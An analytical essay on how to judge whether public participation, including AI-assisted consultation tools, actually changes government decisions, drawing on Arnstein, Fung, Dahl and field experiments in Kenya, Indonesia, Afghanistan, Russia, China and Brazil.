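# Whether AI tools for participatory democracy shift real power or only advise

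## What it means for public participation to change a decision

Public participation is the involvement of people who hold no office in decisions that a government, or sometimes a company, would otherwise make alone. A city can report that residents took part whether the process was binding or advisory. In a binding process, the authority must carry out the result or put it to a vote that decides the matter. For example, residents might propose projects for a neighbourhood fund and vote on them, and the city must spend the fund on the winners. In an advisory process, the authority may lawfully ignore the result. For example, residents might comment on a draft transport plan through a website, and a language model might condense several thousand comments into four pages for a minister, who may sign the plan without reading the summary.

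The neighbourhood fund is an example of participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and choose which ones to fund with part of a public budget. The website depends on an AI civic tool, which is software that uses AI to collect, translate, moderate, mediate, group or summarise public input to a decision. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* mentions a chatbot through which residents of Bogotá share their opinions and a tool in Derry that helps facilitators find common ground in a community dialogue. A citizens' assembly is a group that organisers choose by lot to represent a population. It hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. In quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits, and casting n votes on one item uses n squared credits. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces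 the human participation they depend on. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) lists this prospect among the reasons to ask who should steer AI.

After hearing from the public, an authority may do something it would not otherwise have done, or it may do exactly what it had planned and find that people object less. The second effect is legitimation, a gain in public acceptance of a decision or an authority that comes from having held a participatory process. The two effects are easy to confuse from outside, and people have been trying to separate them since long before AI was used in public participation.

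### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known attempt to define what it means for participation to change a decision is Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). It ranks participation by how much power residents have over the final plan, on eight rungs in three groups. Arnstein drew on three US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation in one of them, Model Cities, which paid cities to plan the renewal of their poorest districts.

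| Rung | Group | What happens | An example of Arnstein's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials seat residents on committees to win their support | Advisory committees that lent their names to urban renewal plans |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials treat the residents as the problem | Tenant groups that housing programmes turned to clean-up campaigns |
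| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information flows one way, from officials to residents | A technical lecture in Providence on where to put playgrounds |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Residents give their views, with no assurance that anyone will heed them | A show of hands in New Haven |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents advise, officials keep the right to decide | A few hand-picked poor residents on a public board |
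| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | Philadelphia, where residents held 5 of 11 seats |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold a majority of seats, or a veto | New Haven, where residents later held 11 of 21 seats |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents run the programme | A development corporation in Harlem |

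New Haven appears twice on Arnstein's ladder of participation because its residents gained power over time. At a meeting of about 300 people, the director of the local anti-poverty agency asked who was for a health clinic and who was against, and called this participation in planning. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. Residents then demanded control of the programme, and a neighbourhood corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant. Such gains were rare. Arnstein counted about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities in which residents had a significant share of power, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate.

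Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification. She wrote that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, and that the real world might have 150 rungs. She also left out obstacles to participation, including racism and paternalism among officials and weak organisation among residents. The political scientist Archon Fung made a more basic objection in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), calling the ladder "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool. Its rungs rank participation by how much influence the public has, and higher rungs are also supposed to be better. Fung thought that in some settings a consultative role suits the public better than full control.

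### Fung's three dimensions

Fung replaced the single scale with three, one of which covers who takes part. At one end are the elected politicians and civil servants who usually decide, and at the other is the public at large. Between them, organisers may open a meeting to anyone, which tends to favour the wealthier and better educated. They may also recruit people who usually stay away, choose participants by lot, or seat either unpaid residents with a strong interest in the issue or paid representatives of organised groups.

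The second dimension is how people communicate and decide. At the low end, they listen. With more effort, they state their preferences or develop them through learning and discussion. Some bodies then make a collective choice, either by adding up and bargaining over existing preferences or by deliberating towards agreement. Fung placed decisions by technical experts at the far end of this scale.

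The third is authority. Many participants can expect only to learn something or feel they have done a civic duty. Others influence officials indirectly, through public opinion, as Fung thinks the 9/11 Commission did with its report. At successively higher levels of authority, participants formally advise officials, govern jointly with them, or directly control a decision or a sum of money.

Considering separately who participates, how they deliberate and what authority they have reveals differences between arrangements that look alike on a ladder of participation. A typical citizens' assembly draws its members by lot, deliberates intensively and has only advisory authority. The participatory budget that the Workers' Party government set up in Porto Alegre, Brazil, after 1989 had open meetings, less emphasis on deliberation and direct authority over capital spending. Fung argues that each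 suits a different problem. If officials have merely lost touch with what the public thinks, an advisory body can correct that. If the existing arrangement benefits the people who run it, he expects them to ignore advice, so the public needs direct authority.

Fung's scheme does not measure how much is being decided. A residents' council with full authority over one playground and a town meeting with full authority over all local taxes sit at the same point on his authority scale. The scheme also leaves out who wrote the question and who could abolish the body next year. Fung and Wright acknowledged in *Countervailing Power in Empowered Participatory Governance* that fair participation depends on the social forces around an institution as well as on its design. Arnstein's angry residents illustrate this.

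Later classifications fill some of the gaps. Ovadya and colleagues, whose scale is meant for AI companies as well as governments, grade the transfer of power from level 0, where the authority decides alone, to level 5. At level 1 the public informs the decision. At level 2 the public produces a fully specified decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 the public's decision is binding. At level 4 the authority commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model. At level 5 the rules about when and how to hold such processes are themselves under democratic control. The levels still do not measure the range of decisions covered.

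Official practice gives the public much less power. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, uses three levels of participation: information, consultation and engagement. Even at engagement, the highest level, public authorities in many cases keep responsibility for the final decision, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). The OECD examined 50 uses of AI for participation in 22 countries within this framework.

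### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

All these schemes describe how an authority sets up a process. The most useful idea for judging whether the process made any difference is older than Arnstein's. In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would call this power, because they would have done it anyway. A policeman who turns the same traffic off its usual route does have power over it. Dahl measures A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance once the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over whether he reads it is 0.98.

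Applied to participation, this gives a definition of influence, the difference that public input makes to a decision compared with what the authority would have decided without it:

influence over X = P(authority does X, if participants choose X) − P(authority does X, if they do not)

A result of 1 means that the authority does whatever the participants choose, while 0 means that it does the same thing regardless of their choice. Only one of the two situations being compared ever happens in a given place, so researchers have to estimate the other using similar places without the process, a random draw, or records of what the authority intended beforehand.

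We can learn little about this difference from the figures organisers usually publish, such as turnout. According to the OECD, Germany's Forum Against Fakes, a 2024 process on disinformation that combined a citizens' assembly with online consultations, drew nearly 424,000 people and more than 1.5 million votes. It presented its recommendations to the interior ministry. Those numbers would be the same whether the ministry had changed its entire policy or none of it. Arnstein used the phrase "participated in participation" to describe what residents get when officials count attendance.

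Participants' satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether they changed a decision. People may be content after a well-run meeting that changed nothing, or furious after losing a vote that changed a great deal. The OECD reports that 69% of people who feel they have a say in government decisions have high trust in government, compared with 22% of those who feel they have none. Even if having a say causes some of that trust, the survey measures only whether people feel they have a say, so a government that wants their trust has a reason to create that feeling in the easiest way available.

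The share of proposals that an authority adopts is a flawed measure of participants' influence. Dahl showed why with the example of a "chameleon" senator, who takes no position of his own, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. If power were measured by how often the Senate's decision matched his vote, he would rank as the most powerful member, even though he influences no one. Similarly, when residents ask for something the council was going to build anyway, their proposal counts as adopted even though it didn't change the decision. Adoption also depends on more than the authority's willingness to listen. Font (2018) found that a proposal's cost and the degree to which it challenges existing policy strongly affect its chances.

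A Belgian case shows how much a count of adopted proposals can mislead. In 2017 the Brussels regional parliament asked 40 randomly selected residents to advise on a ten-year mobility plan, and over four days they produced 74 ideas. *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh 2022) found 48 of these, in whole or in part, in the first version of the plan. Vrydagh also compared the ideas with the coalition agreement and the manifesto of the minister's party, both written before the panel met, and found that 44 already fitted what these decision-makers wanted. The plan included 25 of those 44 in full, compared with 7 of the 30 new ideas. This pattern suggests cherry-picking, in which an authority adopts the proposals it already favours or finds cheap and neglects the rest. It does not prove cherry-picking, because officials had legal objections to some ideas, such as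 a road toll for non-residents only, though Vrydagh could not rule out that the objections were pretexts. The number of matches rose to 55 in the final version, but the people he interviewed doubted that the panel had done much at that stage. The final plan had a longer statement of its motives, and so more text to match.

### Four questions to ask of any process

Dahl's measure always concerns a particular X, and he saw no satisfying way to combine the size of X with the change in probability in one number. The public could have an influence of 1 over the colour of a bench and still have affected only a minor decision. Judging influence therefore takes more information than the probabilities, and the answers to four questions provide most of it.

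Agenda control is the power to set the question, the options and the limits of a process. Arnstein reported that in survey after survey, poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else was possible. She suggested that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if free prepaid health insurance had been on the list. A city could have built every playground the mothers asked for without giving them any say in which options to consider.

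Some advisory processes carry a duty to respond, which means the decision-maker must answer each recommendation publicly but need not adopt it. This rules out silence and makes refusal a little harder, but the recommendations are not binding and the decision-maker still has the final say.

How much money or law a process covers matters most when the authority hands over control of the decision, because authorities give up control of small sums more readily than large ones. One argument against community control in Arnstein's day was that residents could win control of a programme but not get enough money to make it work.

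Participants' influence also depends on who can veto their plans or end the process. In Model Cities, federal law gave the elected city council a final veto over every plan, even where residents held most of the seats on the planning board. Such powers can affect what participants ask for even if no one uses them. Participants who know that the mayor may end the process next year have a reason to ask for things the mayor will tolerate.

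Whether a process is advisory or binding doesn't settle how much influence it has, because advice can change a decision and a binding vote can fail to. In Denver, Model Cities planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions instead. This is only consultation, the fourth rung on Arnstein's ladder, but the planners gave up their original plan after hearing from residents, which is about as clear a case of influence as possible without an experiment.

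The panel's influence in Brussels is harder to judge. Interviewees told Vrydagh that the panel had taught the planners nothing new, but that the minister used its resolution to persuade reluctant parties that residents wanted change. Vrydagh thinks that if the panel had defended the status quo, officials would hardly have dared to propose such an ambitious plan. If he is right, the panel had real influence over whether the plan passed but very little over its contents. For the planners, who already had their policy and called the panel's support a "godsend", the panel provided legitimacy. The evidence is seven interviews with people who had worked on the panel or the plan, one of whom also credited a wider shift in public opinion, so the size of the panel's effect is unknown.

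Conversely, a binding vote can change little. Suppose a city must spend a fund as residents vote, and they vote to resurface a school playground. The public works department already planned to do it, and had the vote gone to something else, the probability that it would have paid for the playground from its ordinary budget is, say, 0.9. The city follows the vote exactly, but the residents' influence over the playground is 1 minus 0.9, or 0.1. Or suppose they choose a skate park that the city would never have built, and the council then cuts the parks budget by the same amount. The residents have decided which park gets the money but have not changed total spending on parks. None of this can be seen from the ballot or the list of finished projects. Someone has to find out what the city would have done without the vote, and the most reliable way is to choose at random which places hold one.

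## Field experiments that vary how much say residents have

Researchers have used random assignment to vary how much say residents have over village projects and community budgets in Kenya, Indonesia, Afghanistan, Russia and China. Most of these experiments looked at more than one outcome, including which projects people ended up with, whether those projects did any good, and how people felt about the process. A vote can change any one of these without changing the others.

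### Infant mortality in Kenya

The largest reported effect on people's lives comes from Elgeyo-Marakwet, a rural county in Kenya's Rift Valley. Touchton and Grillos (2026), in *Designing Local Democracy for Health*, randomly selected 200 of the county's roughly 2,000 villages and gave each a health project worth about $1,000. The projects came from a single list that included piped water, latrines, handwashing stations, maternal health clinics and water filters. In the other 1,800 or so villages, which served as controls, county officials kept allocating development projects as usual, without formally consulting villagers.

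The researchers first surveyed about 150 households in each of the 200 villages and asked them to rank the options. In 67 consultation villages, they held no meeting and delivered the top-ranked item. In 67 voting villages, residents came to a public meeting, heard a description of the options and a summary of the survey, and voted by secret ballot with little discussion. In 66 deliberation villages, before the ballot, facilitators led a structured discussion in which people gave reasons and weighed trade-offs.

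| Villages | Infant deaths per 1,000 births, before | After | Fall | Residents who called the process fair | Average turnout at a later maintenance day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 14.4 | 13.5 | 6.6% | 44% | 28 |
| Consultation | 14.1 | 11.6 | 17.8% | 68% | 51 |
| Voting | 15.3 | 10.3 | 32.7% | 84% | 74 |
| Deliberation | 14.9 | 9.6 | 35% | 91% | 87 |

Touchton and Grillos subtract the fall in infant mortality in the control villages from their headline figures. After that subtraction, infant mortality fell by 22% on average, by 27% with voting and by 29% with deliberation. The same calculation gives a fall of about 11% for consultation. For the three groups pooled, they report p < 0.01, meaning that if the programme had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in fewer than one in a hundred trials. Voting and deliberation each reduced mortality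 more than consultation did, at the weaker 5% significance level, and deliberation did not differ significantly from voting.

The ranking of the three methods is based on few deaths. Touchton and Grillos estimate that the programme prevented about 30 infant deaths in a year across all 200 villages. Given the rates in the table, that implies about 9,000 births a year, or 3,000 for each method. Each group of villages would then have had roughly 30 to 35 deaths after the projects, and the advantage of voting over consultation would be seven or eight deaths. Chance commonly changes the difference between two counts of this size by about eight, so this gap looks less certain than the reported significance suggests. The pooled result is more reliable, with about 95 deaths where the control trend would have led to about 125. Deaths may also be underreported, since some families may conceal an infant's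 death because of stigma.

Participation may not explain all of the gap with the control villages. Every treated village got a health project, while the county could spend a similar sum on anything in a control village. A village with new latrines will probably lose fewer infants than one with a new road, whoever chose the latrines. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, also arranged the purchase and delivery of the treated villages' projects within six months. Surveys, meetings and monitoring brought the total cost to between $1,700 and $2,100 a village. The trial had no control group in which officials picked a health project of the same value from the same list and the same organisation delivered it, which would have isolated the effect of participation more cleanly.

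Comparing the three methods with each other removes most of this problem, because all three groups had the same sum, list and delivery. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of power over the choice. Residents of the consultation villages in effect had a binding say, since the researchers delivered whatever the survey ranked highest. Touchton and Grillos also describe the projects as broadly similar across the three groups, although this is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the deliberation villages picked more cost-effective goods, such as latrines and handwashing stations. If the projects were alike, any real difference in mortality must come from what people did afterwards. Touchton and Grillos think people take better care of a project they have voted on or argued over, and turnout at the maintenance days is consistent with this.

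However, the meetings also taught people about sanitation and water. In one recorded session, a woman said she hadn't known that water filters need changing every few months, and suggested that a handwashing station might be better. This health information could also explain the result, and the trial cannot separate its effect from that of having a vote. Observational studies of Brazilian cities have also linked participatory budgeting to lower infant mortality, so the Kenyan result is not isolated. Still, a fall of a third within a year is a lot to expect from a $1,000 project.

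Of the approaches tested in these trials, consultation is the most similar to an AI civic tool that collects and ranks thousands of preferences. The consultation villages did better than the controls on every measure, but worse than the villages where people met and voted.

### Votes and meetings in Indonesia and Afghanistan

Letting people vote on a local project can make them much happier with it, even when the vote doesn't change the project. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, found this in 49 Indonesian villages applying for small infrastructure grants from a national programme. Each village put forward two proposals, a general one and one chosen only by women. In 32 villages, representatives chose the proposals at meetings attended by about 48 people, from an average population of 2,200. Most of those attending were officials, neighbourhood heads and delegates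 of village groups. In the other 17 villages, every adult could vote in a plebiscite, and on average 807 did, or 79% of those eligible. Both groups of villages chose from projects nominated by their hamlets, one of each kind per hamlet.

For the general proposal, the plebiscites hardly changed the type of project chosen. Roads and bridges won in 59% of plebiscite villages and 61% of meeting villages, and the shares for water and irrigation were also close. Locations shifted somewhat towards smaller and more central hamlets. The plebiscites had a much larger effect on satisfaction. Averaged over both kinds of proposal, they raised the share of villagers who said the project matched their wishes by 21 percentage points, the share who expected to benefit by 18 points, and the share satisfied with the programme by 13 points. The gains were larger for the general proposal alone.

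The plebiscites raised villagers' satisfaction with the proposed projects, but villagers gave these answers before anyone knew which proposals would get money. A forum of representatives from several villages later funded only 12 of the 49 general proposals, so most of the projects were never built.

To check whether people were responding to subtle improvements in the projects, Olken controlled for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet and whether it was the respondent's favourite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect on "chosen in accordance with your wishes" fell only from 0.059 to 0.045. He also found that women were happier with the women's proposal when they had voted on it directly, while men, who had no vote on it, showed no clear gain. Satisfaction therefore seems to have followed the act of voting, which makes this a clear case of legitimation.

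Another reading is that the voters did gain power and used it to bargain. One village head told Olken that he had planned to steer the project to Hamlet Five. When he learned there would be a plebiscite, he persuaded the people of Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby the district for a road for them. If such deals were common, voters could have gained even though the choice of project didn't change. Villagers in the plebiscite group were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had lobbied them, but only two respondents reported an offer of anything in return, so deals probably explain little of the rise in satisfaction. A more basic limit is that the sample had only 49 villages, so Olken could have missed modest changes in what villages chose.

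The women's proposals changed more. Under plebiscites, the chosen projects were more often in poorer hamlets, which suggests that poorer women gained some power. The types of project, however, moved closer to what village leaders wanted, a result of borderline statistical significance. The plebiscite did not change who controlled the agenda. Olken's explanation is that leaders had more sway over nominations in the poorer hamlets, and that poor women then voted for whatever was close enough to use.

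An experiment in Afghan villages was a sharper test because it compared a binding ballot with an advisory meeting. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, studied 250 villages with elected development councils and grants averaging about $31,000. In half of them, the council held an open meeting and then chose projects at its own discretion. In the other half, residents voted by secret ballot, and in more than 92% of villages the project with the most votes got priority. The meetings drew about 143 villagers, a third of the adults, but council members dominated them. Half the council members present spoke, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in twenty of the women.

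Before assigning the methods, the researchers asked ten randomly selected male heads of household in each village, and separate groups of male leaders and leading women, how they would spend a $60,000 grant. They then estimated how much a group's preference for a project raised the project's chance of selection, which is close to Dahl's measure of power. In villages with meetings, projects that the male leaders preferred were more likely to be selected. In villages with referendums, the leaders' preference made no detectable difference. Ordinary men's preferences raised a project's chances under both methods. The effect was somewhat larger under referendums, but the difference could be due to chance. The binding vote reduced the leaders' influence, but it is less clear who gained it. The survey did not cover ordinary women's preferences.

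Referendums also led villages to put projects farther from the headman's house, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from 175 of the villages and is only just significant on one of the two tests. Beath and colleagues also used a simpler measure, whether the chosen projects included the leaders' favourite. On that measure, the difference between the methods held only for the village's top-priority project.

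In the published paper, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017) found no systematic evidence that referendums, which reduced leaders' power, increased the projects' average impact. Villagers in the referendum group still had a better opinion of the local economy and of how their leaders governed. Part of the difference came from which projects were chosen, since people were less satisfied where the leaders' favourite had won. But the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of project, as it had in Indonesia.

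The vote affected choices in Afghanistan but hardly at all in Indonesia. According to a World Bank blog post on the two trials, the Afghan sample was about five times as large, and the Afghan trial compared the vote with a community meeting, while Olken's Indonesian trial compared it with a meeting of representatives. The difference in sample size alone could account for much of the contrast in results.

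Afghan leaders still influenced the options, because the council drew up the list of projects under both the referendum and the meeting method, and about 70% of council heads came from the existing village elite. In both groups of villages, around 40% of the men interviewed after taking part thought that some important projects had not been considered.

### Participatory budgets in Russia and Chengdu

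An authority may also lack the capacity to act on what residents tell it. In *Does Participatory Budgeting Improve Decentralized Public Service Delivery?* (2014), Beuermann and Amelina report a trial in 109 rural Russian settlements. A law that took effect in 2006 required all of them to hold public hearings on their budgets. The 65 settlements in the control group held only these hearings. In 22 others, local officials also received 36 hours of training in participatory budgeting. The remaining 22 received the training and two full-time consultants for a year. The consultants guided them through a cycle in which residents stated their priorities, elected delegates to draft the budget with officials, and met again to check the spending. The elected local council still had to approve the budget, so residents' input remained formally advisory.

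All 22 settlements with consultants completed the action plan that ends the planning stage, but none of the 22 with training alone did. The settlements with consultants collected about $33 more local tax per resident than the controls, a 70% increase, and their residents had a higher opinion of how decisions were made. But across all three regions, Beuermann and Amelina could not distinguish the effects on priority spending or satisfaction from zero.

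The results changed when the regions were split by their experience of self-government. Settlements in Penza had governed themselves for ten years, while those in Adygea and Perm became local governments in the year of the trial. The amounts below are in 2006 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power. The satisfaction index is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Effect of training plus consultants | Penza | Adygea and Perm |
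| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents who attended at least one budget meeting | +13 points | No clear effect |
| Share of residents' top three priorities that officials also ranked in their top three | +20 points, from 68% | No clear effect |
| Yearly spending per resident on housing, utilities, local roads and waste | +$29.80 | No clear effect |
| Yearly local tax revenue per resident | +$37.34 | +$30.22 |
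| Satisfaction with local services | +0.37 | No clear effect |

The agreement on priorities could mean that officials adopted residents' views or that residents adopted theirs, so spending is better evidence of who influenced whom. Residents in all three regions ranked local roads, housing and waste as their top priorities before the trial began, and the Penza settlements with consultants then spent nearly three times as much on these as the average control settlement. This is evidence that residents had substantial influence through an advisory process. In Adygea and Perm, residents paid more tax without getting more of what they had ranked highest. Services there increased only in cultural institutions, which residents had ranked lower.

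Beuermann and Amelina conclude that new local governments had too much else to do. This is plausible, but the trial did not assign experience at random. Penza was the only region with experienced local governments, it differs from the other two regions in many other ways, and only nine of its settlements had consultants.

The Chengdu trial instead examined how a local vote affects people's relations with a government they cannot vote out. Wu, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China*, worked with a programme that the city authorities had started. Residents could propose, discuss and vote on public service projects for their communities, in person or online. The researchers paired similar communities and randomly chose which of each pair would start about six months earlier. They then surveyed 7,851 residents in 19 early communities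 and 20 that were still waiting.

Residents of the early communities were more active in ways unrelated to the budget. They were more likely to have volunteered (by 12.2 percentage points), donated money or goods (10.7), voted in neighbourhood committee elections (7) and expressed their views through the media (5.6). There was no detectable effect on petitioning (−0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −1.1 to 0.8) and no clear effect on giving views to officials. A separate group of 200 people rated petitioning the riskiest of these activities, and effects were generally larger for the safer ones.

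Residents of the early communities saw more need for the central government to improve, scoring 0.16 higher on a four-point scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.25). They were also more satisfied with the country's policies, scoring 0.12 higher on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 0.19). Their demands on local government did not change. Both increases are small, and the average resident of the early communities still rated the need for central improvement slightly below the second of the four levels. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who have had a say locally come to expect one nationally, and that satisfied citizens can be more demanding than indifferent ones. They also note that an authoritarian government might welcome the programme, because it increased volunteering, donations and approval of policy more than attempts to hold the state to account.

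The trial cannot show whether the programme gave residents influence or only legitimised the authorities, because Wu and colleagues did not compare the projects that residents chose with the ones officials would have chosen. It does show that local participation can increase support for a regime and demands on it at the same time, the two political effects people usually predict. All the behaviour data are self-reported, and people who have just taken part in a government programme may feel some pressure to describe themselves as good citizens.

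### From village projects to national policy

In Kenya and Afghanistan, outside organisations helped ensure that the winning project went ahead. Innovations for Poverty Action procured and delivered the Kenyan projects, and contracted charities ran the Afghan programme under rules that tied the grants to the village's choice. A national government rarely faces this kind of outside enforcement. The trials therefore show what happens when an authority follows residents' choice, but provide very little evidence on whether a government would follow a choice it disliked, which is usually the main doubt about national processes.

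The authorities also gave up little. A Kenyan village could choose between latrines and water filters but could not vote to double the county's health budget or to pay for the increase with a new tax. Such decisions impose large losses on people with the means to resist. Touchton and Grillos warn that in other counties, elites who fear losing control may discourage participatory budgeting.

The gains in satisfaction also seem unlikely to carry over to a whole country. Four in five eligible adults voted in the Indonesian plebiscites, and the gains appeared among people who could vote. A national citizens' assembly might seat a hundred people from a population of millions. Everyone else would be in roughly the position of the Indonesian men, who could not vote on the women's proposal and were not clearly more satisfied with it.

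None of the trials lasted long enough for politicians and organised interests to adapt. Wu and colleagues measured effects after six months, and Touchton and Grillos after a year. Even so, there were signs of adaptation in North Sumatra, one of Olken's three areas, where villagers learned how projects would be chosen before they nominated any. Those who expected a plebiscite proposed fewer projects overall, with more roads (the most popular type) and fewer water and sanitation projects. National parties and lobby groups have far more to gain from shaping the options, and they have years to learn how.

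Random assignment is impractical for national decisions because a country has only one pension system and one climate law, whereas a researcher can divide 200 villages into three groups. Evidence on larger decisions has to come from other sources, such as the budgets of cities that adopted participatory budgeting at different times.

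## Spending records from cities with participatory budgeting

Brazilian cities have the longest experience with participatory budgeting. It spread from Porto Alegre, a southern city of about 1.2 million people, where a Workers' Party government introduced it in 1989. Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, counted 169 municipalities that used it in 2001–04, which together held 27% of Brazil's population.

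### Porto Alegre's annual cycle

The year begins with assemblies in each part of the city, open to every resident. Officials report on the works approved the year before. Residents then discuss what their area needs, list the investments they want and elect delegates and budget councillors. The delegates combine the neighbourhood lists into a draft of each region's priorities. The budget councillors sit with elected officials on a participatory council, which sets the criteria for ranking demands and votes on the mayor's investment plan. The ranking also gives weight to the share of people a project would serve, how poor they are and how badly they lack the service. Officials can add their own projects but must discuss them with the council. The plan then goes to the city legislature, and once it passes, the delegates and budget councillors check that the work gets done.

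Brazilian municipal budgets permit spending without requiring it, so the mayor may decline to carry out a project that the budget lists. Participatory budgeting was therefore advisory in law, although Fung credits it with direct authority over capital spending. Residents had political leverage because they knew which projects the mayor had promised and how much money was supposed to go to them, and their delegates reported delays. Legislators also found it harder to reject a plan that had public backing, which, as Gonçalves points out, may have strengthened the mayor against the legislature.

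The Workers' Party had electoral reasons to honour the results of participatory budgeting. Its early support came from unions, organised civil society and parts of the middle class, and its mayors used participatory budgeting to win over the poor (Touchton and Wampler, 2014, *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*). A mayor who ignored the assemblies would have risked losing those votes.

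Turnout grew once people saw results. Fewer than 1,000 people took part in the first two years. Participation reached 8,000 in 1992, after the city had begun to build what residents asked for, and more than 20,000 a year by the late 1990s, which was still under 2% of the population. Participants were poorer than the average resident, more often women, and closer to the Workers' Party, while the budget councillors typically had above-average income or education.

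Between 1989 and 1996, the share of Porto Alegre's households with water services rose from 80% to 98%, and the share of its population on the municipal sewage system from 46% to 85%, according to World Bank figures that Gonçalves cites. Advocates of participatory budgeting often point to gains like these. The figures cannot show how much Porto Alegre would have built without it, because other Brazilian cities were also gaining money and powers after the dictatorship ended.

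Residents' influence through participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre and Belo Horizonte lasted as long as the mayor supported it. A Brazilian mayor can adopt the process without a vote of the legislature, and a later mayor can drop it just as easily. *Porto Alegre*, a World Resources Institute case study by Abers, Brandão and colleagues, reports that political support declined over the years and the city suspended the process in 2017. The study discusses fiscal problems as well as political change. Belo Horizonte's programme also weakened after a change of government. The new administration turned to large infrastructure projects that fitted a federal growth programme, according to the World Economic Forum's *This city's budget is decided by its citizens* (2018).

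### Brazilian cities with and without participatory budgets

Gonçalves followed spending and infant deaths across Brazil from 1990 to 2004. Many municipalities split during those years, so she grouped them into 3,650 areas whose borders stayed constant, and 228 of these adopted participatory budgeting at some point. Her main equation is:

y(i,t) = α(i) + γ(t) + β × PB(i,t) + δ × X(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here y is an outcome in area i in year t, such as the share of the budget that goes to health and sanitation. The term α(i) accounts for characteristics of an area that stay the same throughout the period, such as its geography, and γ(t) accounts for anything that affects the whole country in a given year. PB is 1 if the area uses participatory budgeting, 0 if it does not, and a fraction if only some of its municipalities use it. X contains the mayor's party, the size of the budget and a separate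 trend for each state, and ε is the unexplained variation. The main coefficient, β, is the average change in y associated with participatory budgeting.

Adopting areas were richer, more urban and better educated than the rest at the start. Gonçalves therefore repeated the analysis with narrower comparison groups.

| Comparison | Areas | Change in share of budget for health and sanitation | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 infants |
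| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All areas | 3,650 | +3.3 points | About −2 |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar incomes | 453 | +2.0 points | About −1 |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar education | 440 | +1.9 points | About −1 |
| Adopters only, before and after adoption | 228 | +1.2 points | About −1 |

Total spending per person did not change detectably, so the extra money for health and sanitation came from other parts of the budget, mainly housing and urban works, education and administration. The estimate for spending falls by almost two-thirds between the first row and the last, which suggests that much of the raw difference was due to the kind of city that adopts participatory budgeting. The effect on infant mortality in the three narrower comparisons is significant only at the 10% level.

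The adopters-only estimate may be too low because it partly compares cities that adopted later with cities that adopted earlier. If the effects build up over several years, spending in the earlier adopters is still shifting during that comparison. Even so, 1.2 points is modest next to the 10-point rise in the average municipality's share for health and sanitation over the same period, from 13% to 23%. That rise happened largely because the 1988 constitution gave municipalities more responsibility for health.

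Gonçalves concludes that spending moved towards what residents wanted. Her data do not include the priorities that residents voted for in each city, so this conclusion rests on published lists from a few places, mainly Porto Alegre. Basic sanitation, which municipal accounts usually record under health and sanitation, was among the top three priorities there every year from 1992 to 1999, and street paving was among them in most of those years. Housing spending matched residents' priorities less well. Porto Alegre's assemblies ranked housing first in five of the thirteen years to 2004, but across Brazil participatory budgeting was associated with a smaller share of spending on housing and urban works.

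Touchton and Wampler studied the 253 cities with more than 100,000 people from 1989 to 2008. They matched about 1,100 pairs of city-years, one with participatory budgeting and one without, on population, wealth, politics and region. Participatory budgeting was associated with 6% higher spending per person on health and sanitation, 8% more civil society organisations and 11% lower infant mortality. In cities that had used it for eight or more years, this spending was 23% higher. They found no significant difference in spending in the first four years.

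They take this as a sign that the process changes how a city governs itself, and that the change takes time. But the result might also reflect differences between the cities. Any city with eight years of participatory budgeting by 2008 must have adopted it by about 2000, when it was still an experiment run largely by committed reformers. Cities where it went badly could also abandon it before reaching eight years.

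*Voice, Votes, and Resources* (Boulding and Wampler, 2010), an earlier analysis of the 220 largest cities with data ending in 2000, found weaker effects. Cities with participatory budgeting spent a slightly higher share on health and education, but there was little evidence of better outcomes. Wampler co-wrote both papers, so the difference is probably due more to the later paper's longer period and different method than to the researchers' prior views.

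### The problem of committed governments

A mayor who wants to spend more on poor neighbourhoods may introduce participatory budgeting and build sewers in the same term. The sewers would look like an effect of participation in the data even if the assemblies had changed nothing. Comparing a city with its own past does not remove this problem, because participatory budgeting often begins when a new mayor takes office.

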